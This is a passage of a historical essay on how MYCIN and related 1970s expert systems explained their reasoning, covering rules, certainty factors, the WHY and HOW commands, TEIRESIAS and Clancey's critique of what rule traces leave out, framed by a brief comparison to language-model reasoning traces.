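# Explanation facilities of expert systems and the reasoning traces of language models

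## What expert systems were and why they were asked to explain themselves

An expert system is a program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying knowledge taken from human experts. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, for chemistry and then for medicine. Some had an explanation facility, a part of the program that answered questions about its reasoning and its knowledge. A physician who wondered why the program had requested a certain laboratory result could type one word and read, in English, the rule behind the request. Today's language models produce a similar-looking text called a reasoning trace, which they write before the answer. Whether a reader can learn the same things from both kinds of text depends on how each is produced, and the older kind is easier to analyze.

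One of the best-known expert systems was MYCIN, which advised on the treatment of bacterial infections. *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, edited by Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), collects the project's papers and adds chapters that look back on a decade of work. According to its *Preface*, medical and computer science researchers at Stanford University began the project in the spring of 1972. One chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, defines an expert system by three aims: expert-level solutions to complex problems, a form that people can understand, and enough flexibility to take in new knowledge easily. By this definition, a program that gave good advice but that nobody could understand would fall short as an expert system.

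### The task and the consultation

When a sample contains bacteria, the physician first has to judge whether there is an infection worth treating, because skin, throat and stool normally carry many bacteria and a blood sample can pick up stray organisms on its way to the laboratory. The physician then has to identify the organism, determine which drugs are likely to work against it, and choose among them for a patient who may have an allergy or failing kidneys. Full identification in the laboratory usually takes 24 to 48 hours or more, and a very ill patient cannot wait that long, so the physician has to act on early clues such as the organism's shape and its gram stain, a dye test that divides bacteria into two large classes.

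Many physicians prescribed antibiotics badly. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* cites a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti at a 500-bed community hospital, where a panel of physicians and pharmacists reviewed the treatment of 340 patients on antibiotics. The panel judged 13% of the decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. The Stanford group's first idea was a program that would monitor prescriptions and warn of inappropriate ones. They soon realised that it would need a specialist's knowledge, and that with this knowledge it could also give advice.

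The physician consulted the program at a terminal, typing short answers to the numbered questions it printed. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives excerpts from a consultation about a 55-year-old man. The first questions covered his name, sex and age, and later ones covered the site of the culture (a sample in which the laboratory has grown organisms) and the look of the organism. The physician could mark an answer as uncertain by attaching a number to it. After about fifty questions, the program printed a diagnosis of bacteremia (bacteria in the bloodstream), four candidate organisms, and a prescription for gentamicin with dose, interval and duration.

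### Rules and backward chaining

MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as production rules, eventually about 500 of them. These were IF-THEN statements with premises about a patient or organism and a conclusion with a degree of certainty. RULE036, for instance, concludes with a strength of 0.6 that an organism is bacteroides if it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen). In the program, the rule is written in LISP, then the usual programming language of AI research. The rule's first premise is `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`, where CNTXT stands for whichever organism the program is dealing with.

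The group first tried a semantic network, a diagram of concepts joined by labelled links, but found infectious disease too untidy for it. Asking the project's medical experts for everything they knew also failed. Talking through difficult patients, one small inference at a time, worked. The builders recall in *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* that the experts could examine and criticise each inference once it was written as a separate rule. Readable rules were therefore useful apart from any explanation to a physician at the terminal, because the builders used them to find mistakes in the medicine.

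The rule interpreter is the part of an expert system that decides which rules to try and applies them. MYCIN's interpreter worked mainly by backward chaining. It started from a goal, found rules that could settle it, and treated their premises as new goals. Two of the rules van Melle prints show the procedure.

- RULE032: if a blood culture came from a sterile source, and the organism in it is not a contaminant, then there is strong evidence (0.9) of significant disease associated with the organism.
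- RULE039: if the culture is of blood, the organism is gram-positive, and the laboratory added penicillinase (an enzyme that breaks down penicillin) to the culture, then there is weak evidence (0.4) that the organism is a contaminant.

Suppose the goal is to determine whether the organism is causing significant disease. The interpreter searches for rules that draw conclusions about this and finds RULE032. Its first premise, the sterile source, is already settled, but the second depends on whether the organism is a contaminant. That becomes a new goal, and a second search finds RULE039. The site and the stain are known, but the penicillinase is not, and no rule can supply it, so the program asks the physician. If the answer is yes, RULE039 succeeds, and its conclusion counts against the second premise of RULE032. If the physician does not know, the interpreter ignores RULE039 and tries any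 other rules about contamination.

The same rules could also be run from data to conclusions, which is called forward chaining. But then the physician would have had to decide beforehand which facts to enter, and the program would have had to interpret the physician's own wording. Backward chaining let the program choose the questions and the physician answer most of them in a word. It also meant that the program asked each question because a rule needed the answer, and tried each rule in pursuit of a goal. Physicians complained that the questions came in a strange order, so the builders later had the program print a fixed set of opening questions about each new culture or organism, whether or not a rule needed the answers yet.

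### Certainty factors

The medical experts seldom offered rules that held without exception. They used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", as the builders report in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. MYCIN therefore attached a certainty factor to each conclusion, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true) for how strongly the evidence opposes or supports it. When the premises of a rule are uncertain, the interpreter multiplies the rule's own certainty factor by the lowest of theirs. RULE036 has a factor of 0.6, so if its weakest premise has a factor of 0.8, the rule supports bacteroides with 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

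Several rules may support the same conclusion. If one contributes a positive factor x and another a positive factor y, the combined factor is

x + y(1 − x)

If the first rule gives a certainty factor of x, a second rule with factor y closes a fraction y of the remaining gap between x and 1. Factors of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76, in either order. The total can never pass 1, but many weak rules can bring it closer to 1 than one might want. Ten rules with factors of 0.2 give 0.89.

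According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, most of these numbers combine how likely a conclusion is with how harmful it would be to overlook it, though they are easy to mistake for probabilities. The rule for burn patients favours *Pseudomonas* over other organisms that can infect burns, partly because *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists the common antibiotics. A physician could not tell from the number how much reflected evidence and how much reflected caution. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later described the method's limits and recommended replacing it with one grounded in probability theory.

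In 1979 William Clancey and Gregory Cooper, two members of the group, tested how much the exact values of the rules' factors mattered to the advice. They reran ten meningitis cases with the factors rounded to coarser and coarser scales. On the coarsest scale, where a positive factor could only become 0, 0.5 or 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended therapy changed in only three. Ten cases is a small sample, and because a single antibiotic often covers many organisms, the therapy can stay the same when the diagnosis changes. Still, the result suggests that the advice depended mostly on the content of the rules, which a physician could read.

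### From RULE to WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging aid. Every question the early program asked came from a rule, so Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in LISP. At their weekly meetings, the group agreed that showing the rule in English would help justify the question to a physician. They gave the program English phrases for its medical terms and functions, which it combined so that RULE printed a readable sentence. As the builders recount in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, this was the only explanation MYCIN could give when the first journal article on it appeared in 1973.

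*Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making* (Gorry, 1973) gave them a reason to go further. It discussed a program for acute kidney failure that Gorry's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built on decision analysis, a mathematical method for choosing between actions with uncertain outcomes. The program made good decisions, but Gorry thought that the method suited small, well-defined choices and could not be the only basis for helping clinicians. He named explanation among the problems that a better program would have to solve. He argued that experts who are to use and improve a program directly need its reasons "in terms that the physician can understand". They need to see the steps of a deduction and the facts used in it so that they can correct any errors. They must also be able to find out easily what information the program holds on a given subject.

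By that standard RULE was not enough, because it showed only one rule of the deduction. Randall Davis, who joined the project around this time, turned it into WHY. A physician could repeat WHY to move from the current rule to the goal it served, and from there up to the topmost goal. Davis also added HOW, which led down the other branches of the reasoning. Both commands relied on a history tree, the program's record of the rules it had tried. Gorry had written about the experts who build and improve such programs. The Stanford group suspected that physicians who only used the programs needed explanations just as much, and later asked physicians about this in a survey.

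*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* says that explanation was not a primary focus of the original conception of MYCIN, and that the builders could no longer recall when anyone first put the idea into words. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, in the same book, instead describes explanation as a major design requirement "from the start". The dates partly reconcile the two accounts. The group's first grant application, of October 1973, lists explanation second among three goals, between giving advice and acquiring rules from experts, but by then the work was about a year and a half old. Explanation was therefore a goal by the time the group applied for funding, but probably not when they first imagined the project.

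MYCIN's explanation facility could explain only what the interpreter did with rules. Because Shortliffe had written the last step of a consultation, the choice of drugs, as ordinary LISP code, MYCIN could not for some years justify its prescriptions as it did its diagnoses. Clancey later redesigned that step to make it explainable.

### What the explanations were for

By 1984 builders had identified five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain its reasoning: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Builders need to understand what the program knows and how it reasons so they can maintain it, and users need the same understanding to use it well. Debugging matters because the rules are added piece by piece. Education matters because users who learn something from a program are likely to use it again. Acceptance matters because potential users and managers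 will trust a program's conclusions on new cases more readily if its reasoning on a few test cases looks sensible to them. Persuasion concerns the particular recommendation. The physician is morally and legally responsible for acting on it, and so must understand, and sometimes be persuaded, that it is appropriate.

Persuading a physician seems to differ from helping one understand, though the builders held that both require the same view into the rules. A physician who understands the reasoning can reject it, and the group's design requirements called for giving users enough information to decide whether to follow the advice. An explanation meant to persuade succeeds only if the physician goes along. Suppose a diagnosis rests on one rule of strength 0.4 and one hesitant answer. Anyone who wants the physician to understand the case has to show both weaknesses, while anyone who wants the prescription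 filled would do better to leave them out. Omitting them does little harm when the advice is right, but a more persuasive explanation is more dangerous when the advice is wrong.

An explanation is legible if a competent human reader can follow it, faithful if it reports what produced the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The first version of RULE, which displayed raw LISP, was faithful in what it showed, but few physicians would have found it legible.

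An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. MYCIN, for example, could not at first explain its choice of drug. Its programmers could have covered the gap by attaching a stock sentence to each drug, though they did not. Every prescription of penicillin would then have come with the remark that penicillin is effective and rarely toxic, even if the program had chosen it only because the patient's weak kidneys ruled out the drug it had ranked first. The physician would have found this sound medical reason convincing, but would not have learned why the program passed over the other drug.

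The stock sentence would also be a post-hoc explanation, meaning one constructed after the output by a process other than the one that produced the output. Such an explanation may still be accurate, as this one would be whenever the code had weighed toxicity. HOW could also print its answer after MYCIN had reached a conclusion, but that answer was not post-hoc in this sense because it came from the record the rule interpreter made as it worked.

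## How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanation facility drew on the system's rules and a record of how the rule interpreter had used them. When a physician typed WHY, the program found the relevant rule in that record and translated it into English. The builders could not have written these answers beforehand, because there were so many rules and each patient was different.

### Translating the rules

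MYCIN's builders wrote every rule from a small set of standard primitives. Scott, Clancey and colleagues give the number as 60 in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. One primitive, the function `SAME`, tests whether a parameter has a certain value. A parameter is any characteristic of a patient, culture or organism that the program may need, such as the gram stain. Another function, `CONCLUDE`, adds a conclusion to the data about the patient.

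The program translated a rule part by part, using English phrases attached to every function, parameter and list. These phrases often had gaps to fill. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives the example of the clause `(GRID (VAL CNTXT PORTAL) PATH-FLORA)`, which looks up the bacteria that usually enter the body by a given route. The phrase for `GRID` is "the (2) associated with (1) is known", with the numbers marking the places for its two arguments. The second argument, `PATH-FLORA`, has the phrase "list of likely pathogens". The first contains `PORTAL`, whose phrase is "the portal of entry of *", and the program replaces the asterisk with "the organism". Once the program has filled both gaps, the physician reads that the list of likely pathogens associated with the organism's portal of entry is known.

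Each function also had a template, which other parts of the program used to interpret its arguments. The template for `CONCLUDE` was `(CNTXT PARM VALU TALLY CF)`. The five places held the object in question, the parameter, its value, the certainty of the rule's premise and the rule's own certainty factor. For each parameter, the program also kept a list of the rules that draw conclusions about it. When a physician asked which rules could identify an organism as *Neisseria*, the program took the list for identity and kept only the rules with `NEISSERIA` in the `VALU` place. One of these, RULE009, concludes *Neisseria* with a strength of 0.8 if the organism is gram-negative and a coccus, meaning round.

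Because the English phrases were attached to the parts of rules, a new rule built from standard parts needed no description of its own. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) points out that the stored form of a rule was executable LISP code. LISP ran this code to test the premise and draw the conclusion, and the explanation facility translated the same code into English. If a builder changed a condition in a rule, the next printout therefore changed too, whereas a programmer can change ordinary code and forget to update the comment beside it. The phrases for the parts were still handwritten, and a wrong phrase for one function would have garbled the translation of every rule that used it, though a mistake repeated so often would have been easier to notice.

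The program also put certainty factors into words. It translated a factor of 0.8 or more as "strongly suggestive evidence", one from 0.4 up to 0.8 as "suggestive evidence", and anything lower as "weakly suggestive evidence", and printed the number in brackets. The sentences were accurate but could be clumsy, and Shortliffe describes the translation of one complicated rule as "somewhat stilted English".

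### The history tree

The interpreter chained backward using two procedures that called each other. MONITOR checked a rule's premise one clause at a time, and FINDOUT fetched any missing value. For laboratory data, FINDOUT prompted the physician first and tried the rules only if the physician did not know. For parameters that required judgement, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried the rules first.

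While these procedures ran, the program built up its history tree. Each node of the tree stands for a goal, a parameter whose value the interpreter wanted. The node holds the number of the question that the program put to the physician, if it asked one, and the rules it tried. For each rule it records success, or the clause that failed. When a rule's premise raised a new goal, the program placed the new node beneath the node that held the rule. Scott and colleagues print part of the tree for an organism that the program calls ORGANISM-1. In outline it looks like this:

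- Identity of ORGANISM-1: question 7; RULE009 (failed, clause 1), RULE003 (succeeded)
  - Gram stain of ORGANISM-1: question 11; no rules
  - Category of ORGANISM-1: RULE037 (succeeded)
    - Whether the infection is hospital-acquired: question 15; no rules

The entry for RULE009 looks like a mistake. The organism was a gram-negative rod, so it met the rule's first clause, which requires a gram-negative organism, but should have failed the second, which requires a coccus. The mistake is presumably in the drawing, since the interpreter noted the failed clause automatically.

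### Going up with WHY and down with HOW

MYCIN's explanation facility had two parts. The reasoning status checker answered a few fixed commands, including WHY and HOW, during a consultation. The general question answerer answered typed questions during the consultation and afterwards.

For the tree above, Scott and colleagues print a dialogue with the reasoning status checker. It starts with the program's question 15, whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, when the interpreter is at the lowest node. The physician responds by typing WHY.

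The program first expands the command into a full question, because a bare WHY can mean several things and the builders did not want to interpret free English at this stage. It then goes up one node, to the category of the organism, and displays RULE037, the rule that connects the two goals. Three clauses of the rule's premise are already settled: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The remaining clause, which prompted the program's question, is that the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital. If that is true, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. RULE037 also gives weak evidence (0.1) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, but the program prints this conclusion second because it does not concern the current goal.

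The physician types WHY again, and the program goes up another node, to the identity of the organism. It finds RULE003, the rule that uses the category. One clause, that the blood culture came from a sterile source, is already settled. The open clause compares the organism with the known members of its category. The rule gives strong evidence (0.9) for each member that has the same oxygen requirement and grows in the same formation. The physician can now see that the answer to question 15 helps to settle the organism's category, which in turn narrows down its identity.

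Each line of these answers is numbered so that the physician can ask about it with HOW. The physician enters HOW 1.3 to ask how the program established that the organism is facultative. The node for this parameter is outside the printed part of the tree and contains RULE027, which gave a certainty of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. The physician enters HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain. That node has no rules, only question 11, so the program prints "You said so" and the question number.

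RULE037 uses the gram stain, but the gram stain node is beneath identity, next to the category node, because FINDOUT looked for each parameter of an organism only once. The node stayed under the first rule that needed it, probably RULE009, and later rules used the stored value. The tree therefore follows the order in which the interpreter worked. To answer HOW, the program sometimes had to fetch a node from another branch.

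The first WHY answer lists the facultative organism among the things "already established", and only HOW shows that the evidence was 0.8 one way and 0.2 the other. By Shortliffe's account, the function `SAME` treated a clause as true if its certainty was above 0.2, so "established" could mean anything from slightly likely to certain. The 0.8 that WHY displayed for the Enterobacteriaceae is the strength of the rule, not the certainty of the conclusion. If the physician answers question 15 with a definite no and the other clauses are certain, the conclusion's certainty is the rule's 0.8 times the facultative clause's 0.8, or 0.64. Both printed statements are correct, but a physician who stops after the first WHY may be more confident than the program's numbers allow.

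### Questions in ordinary English

WHY and HOW followed the current line of reasoning. A physician might also want to know what rules the program had on some subject, or why it had ignored a finding. The general question answerer handled these questions with a dictionary of about 1,400 words from infectious disease, some 50 patterns for recognising types of question, and a routine, called a specialist, for each type. The builders described its language processing as crude, but it worked because physicians asked about a narrow subject in technical words that seldom had two meanings.

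Scott and colleagues show how the program answers a question about when it decides that an organism is a contaminant. The program first replaces each word with a standard synonym, so "decide" becomes "conclude". It then matches the sentence to a pattern for questions about the rules in general, part of which describes the conclusion the rules must reach. A question about the current patient would have to name an object, such as ORGANISM-1. Next, the program uses its dictionary to link the words in the question to parameters, each with a weight. "Contaminant" is linked to the parameter of that name with a weight of 4, and the program drops weaker candidates. Finally, the specialist retrieves all the rules that conclude something about contamination, lists ten by number, and lets the user print any of them.

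To answer a question about a consultation, the specialist looked in the history tree, chose a sentence pattern that suited what it found, and filled in the rule, the value and the certainty. The hardest questions were about things that had not happened. When a physician asked why the program had ruled out *Streptococcus*, the specialist had to find every rule that could have concluded *Streptococcus* and then look up what had happened to each. It found only RULE033. The interpreter had never tried that rule because its second clause requires a coccus and the organism was definitely a rod.

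Physicians could pursue such an answer through several steps. In one printed series, a physician asks whether the program obtained a complete blood count. It did not, because only RULE109 needed the count. That rule helps determine whether an organism is a contaminant, which the program never needed to determine. The physician asks why. Six rules would have used that information, but none of them succeeded. The physician picks RULE159 and learns that it failed at its first clause, which requires some suspicion that the organism is a certain *Corynebacterium*. One more question brings up the list of suspected organisms, which does not include the *Corynebacterium*.

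The specialists could also handle a question that rested on a mistake. If a physician asked why the program had not concluded that an organism was *E. coli* when it had, the specialist explained how the program reached that conclusion. But the facility had almost no general logic. To find out whether two organisms had the same identity, a physician had to ask for the identity of each and compare the answers.

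### The arithmetic behind an *E. coli* diagnosis

When a physician asked how the program knew that ORGANISM-1 was *E. coli*, the specialist listed three rules. Beside each it printed the cumulative certainty after that rule and the last question asked before it. It did not print how much each rule had contributed, but the combining formula from the previous section makes it possible to work this out. If the certainty was x before a rule and z after it, then z = x + y(1 − x), and the rule's contribution is

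y = (z − x) / (1 − x)

For RULE084 this gives (0.55 − 0.47) / 0.53, or about 0.15. For RULE003 it gives (0.74 − 0.55) / 0.45, or about 0.42.

| Rule | Last question before it | Cumulative certainty | Rise | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULE021 | 20 | 0.47 | | uncertain |
| RULE084 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.08 | about 0.15 |
| RULE003 | 24 | 0.74 | 0.19 | about 0.42 |

RULE003 alone would have supported *E. coli* with 0.42, but it raised the total by only 0.19 because little room was left below 1. Subtracting one total from the next therefore understates the support from the later rules by about half.

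Under the list, the specialist also printed that the physician had suggested *E. coli*, with a certainty of 0.3, in answer to question 9. This makes the contribution of RULE021 uncertain. Shortliffe explains that the program stored a value in the same way whether it came from a rule or from the user, and kept the source in a separate record. Question 9 came well before RULE021 drew its conclusion, so the 0.47 probably already includes the physician's 0.3. In that case RULE021 contributed only (0.47 − 0.3) / 0.7, or about 0.24, and a physician who took the 0.47 as the program's independent opinion would be counting their own suggestion twice.

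The list also doesn't show why RULE003 contributed so little. In the dialogue about the hospital infection, this rule has a strength of 0.9. The interpreter multiplies a rule's strength by the certainty of its premise, so if the strength was the same here, the premise's certainty must have been only about 0.47. The physician would have had to ask about the rule's clauses one by one to find the least certain one.

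### Faithful at the level of rules

Still, the account was faithful in the sense defined earlier, because it described what had actually produced the output. In the rule-based part of MYCIN, a value could enter the patient's data only if a rule concluded it or the physician supplied it, and the program recorded either event as it happened. When the interpreter carried out a rule's conclusion, it stored the details with the rule. When it asked a question, it stored the question's number, the parameter, the object concerned and the rule that had led to the question. The explanation facility printed its answers from these records and could not substitute a more presentable rule, so if HOW displayed RULE027, that rule had run and had given that result.

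The builders therefore only had to make sure that the code for recording and printing worked. If a separate process had composed the explanations, they would have needed experiments to show that the explanations matched the reasoning. Working code guaranteed an accurate report of which rules the interpreter had used and with what result. It did not guarantee an explanation of why a rule was medically correct or why the interpreter took up one goal before another, since the rules did not contain this information. The guarantee also did not fully cover the fixed opening questions about each new culture or organism, since no rule had yet called for the answers.

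A more serious gap was that the facility could read the rules but not the interpreter. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes three ways an explanation facility could have knowledge of the interpreter. It could read the interpreter's code, as it reads the rules; it could consult a stored description of how the interpreter works; or the programmers could build their own understanding of the interpreter into the specialists. MYCIN's builders chose the third. They thought this approach was unworkable for a large number of rules, but there was only one interpreter.

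As a result, every answer about control depended partly on what a programmer had believed when writing the specialist. This mattered most for questions about what had not happened. The tree recorded which clause had made a rule fail, but if the program had never looked for a parameter, the specialist had to combine the record with its built-in knowledge of when the interpreter would have needed it.

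The answer about RULE033 shows how this could have gone wrong. In Shortliffe's description of the 1975 program, MONITOR works through the clauses of a premise in order, starting with the first. In the answer about *Streptococcus*, the interpreter never tries RULE033, because the second clause is already known to be false. The builders seem to have later added a check for such clauses. If so, they also had to make sure that the specialists described the new behaviour, and nothing in the design would have caught an oversight. If they had missed this, physicians would have read a clear, confident but false account of why a rule had played no part.

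### Correcting the rules with TEIRESIAS

A faithful rule trace helps people find mistakes. Davis built a program called TEIRESIAS that used MYCIN's record to help an expert trace a wrong conclusion to its cause. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) compares two ways of getting knowledge out of an expert. One is to ask what information about a patient the program needs. The other is to show the expert a case the program got wrong, along with the facts and rules it used, and ask what the expert knows that would have prevented the mistake. The second question is much easier to answer, especially in a field where nobody has written the rules down.

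Davis prints a complete session from December 1975. MYCIN has just attributed a patient's bacteremia to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. TEIRESIAS asks whether these identities are correct, and the expert replies that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a kind of *Proteus* are missing. The expert could search for the error alone but chooses to let TEIRESIAS guide the search.

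TEIRESIAS starts with the organism wrongly included in the diagnosis and displays the rule behind it, RULE184. This rule gives weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas* if the organism's category is not known and the organism is a gram-negative, facultative rod. TEIRESIAS asks the expert whether the rule is correct. The expert says it is, but its first clause should have failed because the program should have been able to work out that the category was Enterobacteriaceae.

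TEIRESIAS then displays the two rules that could have led to that conclusion, with a star beside the clause that stopped each one. RULE116 applies only if the gram stain is unknown, and RULE050 only if the patient acquired the infection in hospital. The expert considers both rules correct and agrees that neither should have applied here. The remaining explanation is that a rule is missing, and TEIRESIAS can now describe that rule quite precisely. It must conclude that the category is Enterobacteriaceae and apply to this patient.

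The expert types a rule in simple English: if the patient's infection is primary bacteremia, and the site is one of the sterile sites, there is evidence of 0.8 that the category is Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS converts this into LISP, translates the LISP back into English and asks for approval. Its first attempt has four conditions instead of two, and one of them requires that the patient acquired the infection in hospital. The error occurs because TEIRESIAS matches single words to the phrases attached to the primitives, and "infection" occurs in several of these. When the expert corrects the first condition, TEIRESIAS proposes to drop the hospital condition, since it does not allow the same word to have two senses in one line. The expert deletes the wrong condition and restores it before arriving at the two intended conditions. Without the translation back into English, the expert might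 have approved a rule with an unintended requirement.

TEIRESIAS next compares the new rule with the older ones. It reports that most rules about the category that mention the site and the infection also mention the portal of entry, and it offers to add such a clause. The expert agrees, and TEIRESIAS fills in the gastrointestinal tract, the answer given for this patient. It then reports that most of these rules also draw a conclusion about the organism's identity, but the expert declines to add one. Finally, TEIRESIAS prompts the expert for the reason for adding the rule, and stores the reply with the author's name, the date and the patient's number. The reply is that the system had failed to conclude the category and had therefore let RULE184 go wrong. This records how the rule came about but gives no medical reason for believing it.

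At the end, TEIRESIAS reruns the consultation with the saved answers. MYCIN now lists *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, as the expert wanted. The one new rule corrects three errors. Once the program can conclude the category, RULE184 fails, and another rule that depends on the category succeeds and adds the two missing organisms.

The rerun tested the explanation as well as the new rule. According to the trace, *Pseudomonas* was on the list because RULE184 had found no category. If this account had been merely plausible, supplying the category would probably have made no difference. In the rerun, *Pseudomonas* disappeared from the list, as it should have if the trace was faithful.

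### Rule models

The suggestion about the portal of entry came from a rule model, a summary of the existing rules on one topic. The model for the category of an organism covered six rules. It listed the parameters that usually appeared in their premises and conclusions, and the ones that tended to appear together. TEIRESIAS computed these models with simple thresholds and updated them whenever an expert changed a relevant rule.

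The models also helped TEIRESIAS interpret what an expert had typed. It often found several possible readings of a line, and scored each by how well it fitted the words and how closely it resembled the existing rules. Resemblance counted for more, so the program tended, as Davis puts it, to "hear what it expects to hear". MYCIN's question answerer used the models too. When a physician asked how the program identified *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, it could begin by summarizing that the rules generally use the site of the culture, the gram stain and the shape of the organism, and that the last two tend to appear together. Experts could also ask where the program's knowledge was weakest. In Davis's example, TEIRESIAS replied that it had only two rules for identifying enterococcus and asked for another. Davis admits that the number of rules is a poor measure of ignorance, because three or four rules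 may cover all there is to know about some subjects.

A new rule's resemblance to older rules is weak evidence that it is medically correct. When TEIRESIAS referred to "most rules" about the category, it was relying on six, and one of them, RULE116, mentions the site and the infection but not the portal of entry. The expert accepted the suggestion, which restricted the new rule to organisms that had entered through the gastrointestinal tract. Davis concedes that the right condition might be more general, and that the models work only if the existing rules are correct and typical of those still to come. Otherwise the program may "continue stubbornly down the wrong path".

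Davis arranged the session as a demonstration. He produced the error by deleting a rule from MYCIN, and he seems to have played the expert himself, since TEIRESIAS addresses the expert as Dr. Davis. A single missing rule is also the ideal case for a program that repairs one rule at a time. Davis recommended the method for the later stages of building an expert system, when most of the rules are in place, and he had no general way to predict how a new rule would affect a large rule base. He also assumed that the interpreter was sound. An expert could report that a conclusion was wrong even though every rule behind it seemed right, but Davis offered this option only as a last resort, for cases where the interpreter might be at fault.

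## What a rule trace leaves out

MYCIN's rules had come from human experts, so Clancey expected that medical students could learn from them. He built GUIDON, a tutoring program that taught the content of MYCIN's rules by discussing a patient's case with a student. It was running by early 1979. About 200 additional rules about teaching determined what the program did at each point in the conversation. These were general enough that, after about an hour of adjustment, GUIDON could also tutor from the rules of an expert system for structural engineering. But GUIDON could teach much less from the medical rules than Clancey had expected.

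*From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) includes part of a session that went wrong. GUIDON asked a student which organisms might be causing an infection. The student proposed *Neisseria meningitidis* and gave the patient's age, 34, as evidence. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this organism, although MYCIN had a rule that made *Neisseria* a candidate in patients between 15 and 55. MYCIN had not applied the rule because it had other clauses still to settle, so GUIDON rejected the student's answer. GUIDON could not tell that age was the clause that pointed to *Neisseria*.

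Age has a different function in RULE535. This rule gives evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) and *E. coli* (0.2) if a patient with bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age clause is there to stop the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, and being over 17 is not evidence for either organism. Clancey calls this a screening clause. MYCIN stored and printed it in the same form as the clause about alcoholism, so a student reading the rule would have to work out which of the two mattered medically.

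*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article by Clancey, examines MYCIN's rule base with a teacher's questions in mind. It identifies three kinds of knowledge that the rule writers relied on but never recorded: support, the reasons why a rule is correct; structure, the relations between the concepts in the rules; and strategy, the plan for what to pursue first. Davis had already acknowledged part of this in 1976, when he pointed out that his WHY command could only mean "how is this information useful?" because MYCIN had no justifications for its rules and no knowledge of planning.

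### Support: why a rule is correct

Clancey's best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8 years old. The rule had puzzled him for years. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he wrote an essay in April 1975, three months after joining the project, on why this simple rule was so difficult to understand. The rule exists because tetracycline settles in a child's growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could follow the rule without this information, so the experts had left it out.

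The omission matters when a case is unusual. Suppose a child has an infection that is likely to be fatal, and tetracycline is the best drug against it. A physician who knows that the rule protects the child's teeth can decide to break the rule. MYCIN could not make that decision, and its printed rule would not help a user make it either, because a rule against a drug that stains teeth could look the same as a rule against a drug that stops the heart.

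Adding the reasons for a rule to its trace is hard because a causal explanation has no natural end. An explanation that a drug blackens teeth could go on to how the drug binds to bone, and then to the chemistry of the bond. Clancey thinks most people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something they already understand. Most readers can stop at the blackened teeth, because they already understand why an undesirable effect on the body might make a drug a bad choice. An explanation facility would therefore need information about its reader as well as about medicine.

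Some rules need far less explanation. MYCIN's rule that a male patient is not pregnant rests on common knowledge, and its rule that identifies bacteroides from stain, shape and oxygen requirement rests on the properties of that class of organism. Naming the kind of reason is enough for such rules. The difficult rules are causal, and even their certainty factors need explaining. Clancey found that these factors mixed likelihood with caution, as the builders had described. So if new research showed that an organism was half as common as the experts had thought, nobody could tell from a factor of 0.4 how far to lower it.

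Clancey wrote a small program to show what a causal explanation might look like. It covered MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis and related each to a standard course of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies there and causes symptoms. Its explanation of the alcoholism rule was that alcoholic patients may breathe in secretions, which carry organisms from the mouth and throat to the lungs, and that they are compromised hosts, meaning their defences against infection are weak. The reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat and can travel in the blood from the lungs to the brain's membranes.

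The program first had to set aside the screening clauses and the clauses that only described the setting, such as the one requiring meningitis. In the vast majority of rules, only one clause remained. This suggests that much of what MYCIN printed in answer to WHY served to control the consultation, and that the medical content of a typical rule was one link between a finding and a cause.

### Structure: how the concepts are related

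MYCIN's rules often mention *E. coli*, but the knowledge base contains no statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The people who wrote the rules knew that it is and wrote them accordingly, so the program reached sensible conclusions. If someone had added a rule that gave *E. coli* as a cause of viral meningitis, no statement about what *E. coli* is would have contradicted it.

A rule about white blood cells shows how much a reader has to supply. If a complete blood count is available and the white count is below 2.5, the rule gives evidence for *E. coli* (0.75), *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.5) and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.5). Clancey fills in the steps between the premise and the conclusion:

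- A white count below 2.5 is a sign of leukopenia, a shortage of white blood cells.
- Leukopenia is a form of immunosuppression, which makes the patient a compromised host.
- Bacteria that normally live in the body can then cause an infection.
- These bacteria include the gram-negative rods, and the three organisms in the rule belong to that group.

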